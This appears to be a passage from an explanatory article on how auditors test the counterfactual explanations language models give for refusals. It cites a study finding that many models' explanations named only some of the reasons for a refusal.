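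Barach did not test a language model, and the method would be harder to apply to one. A résumé can reveal someone's sex through a name, a pronoun, a school or a sports team, and editing one of these may change something else. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the factors they considered because the edited résumés differed in other ways.

### Running the stated change

An auditor should test any counterfactual that a language model gives, such as the income of 37,000 euros for Ana. One session may not be enough if the case is close to the decision boundary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs. If a model approves an application in 60% of sessions, two identical copies will get different decisions 48% of the time. The auditor should therefore submit the original and the altered version many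 times and compare how often each is approved. An audit that scores every application twice needs the same repetition.

If the change works, the auditor next looks for a smaller one. Suppose the model's answer is that Ana needed an income of 90,000 euros. The auditor can try 62,000, halfway between that and her actual income, and keep halving the gap between the highest income that fails and the lowest that succeeds. With a stable model, six queries are enough to find the boundary at 40,000, to the nearest thousand. This method works only if a higher income never counts against her. The auditor should also change features that the explanation did not mention, such as sex.

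A model can give a true reason for a refusal without identifying a change that would reverse it, so the change itself has to be tested, even when the rules are known. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained refusals by systems with fixed written rules. The models were given the rules and did not have to predict their own behaviour. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. A small model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced them and applied again, it would still have been refused.

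Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% had this problem. The strongest models did much better. In 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons for refusal, their explanations mentioned features that could be changed to reverse the decision, though many models that reasoned before answering did worse when there were four or more reasons. This measure is lenient because an explanation succeeds if some change to the features it mentions would reverse the decision, even if it doesn't say which change to make.

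Arunkumar V asked another language model whether the reasons were correct, and it approved nearly all of them. A strong model did catch the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.
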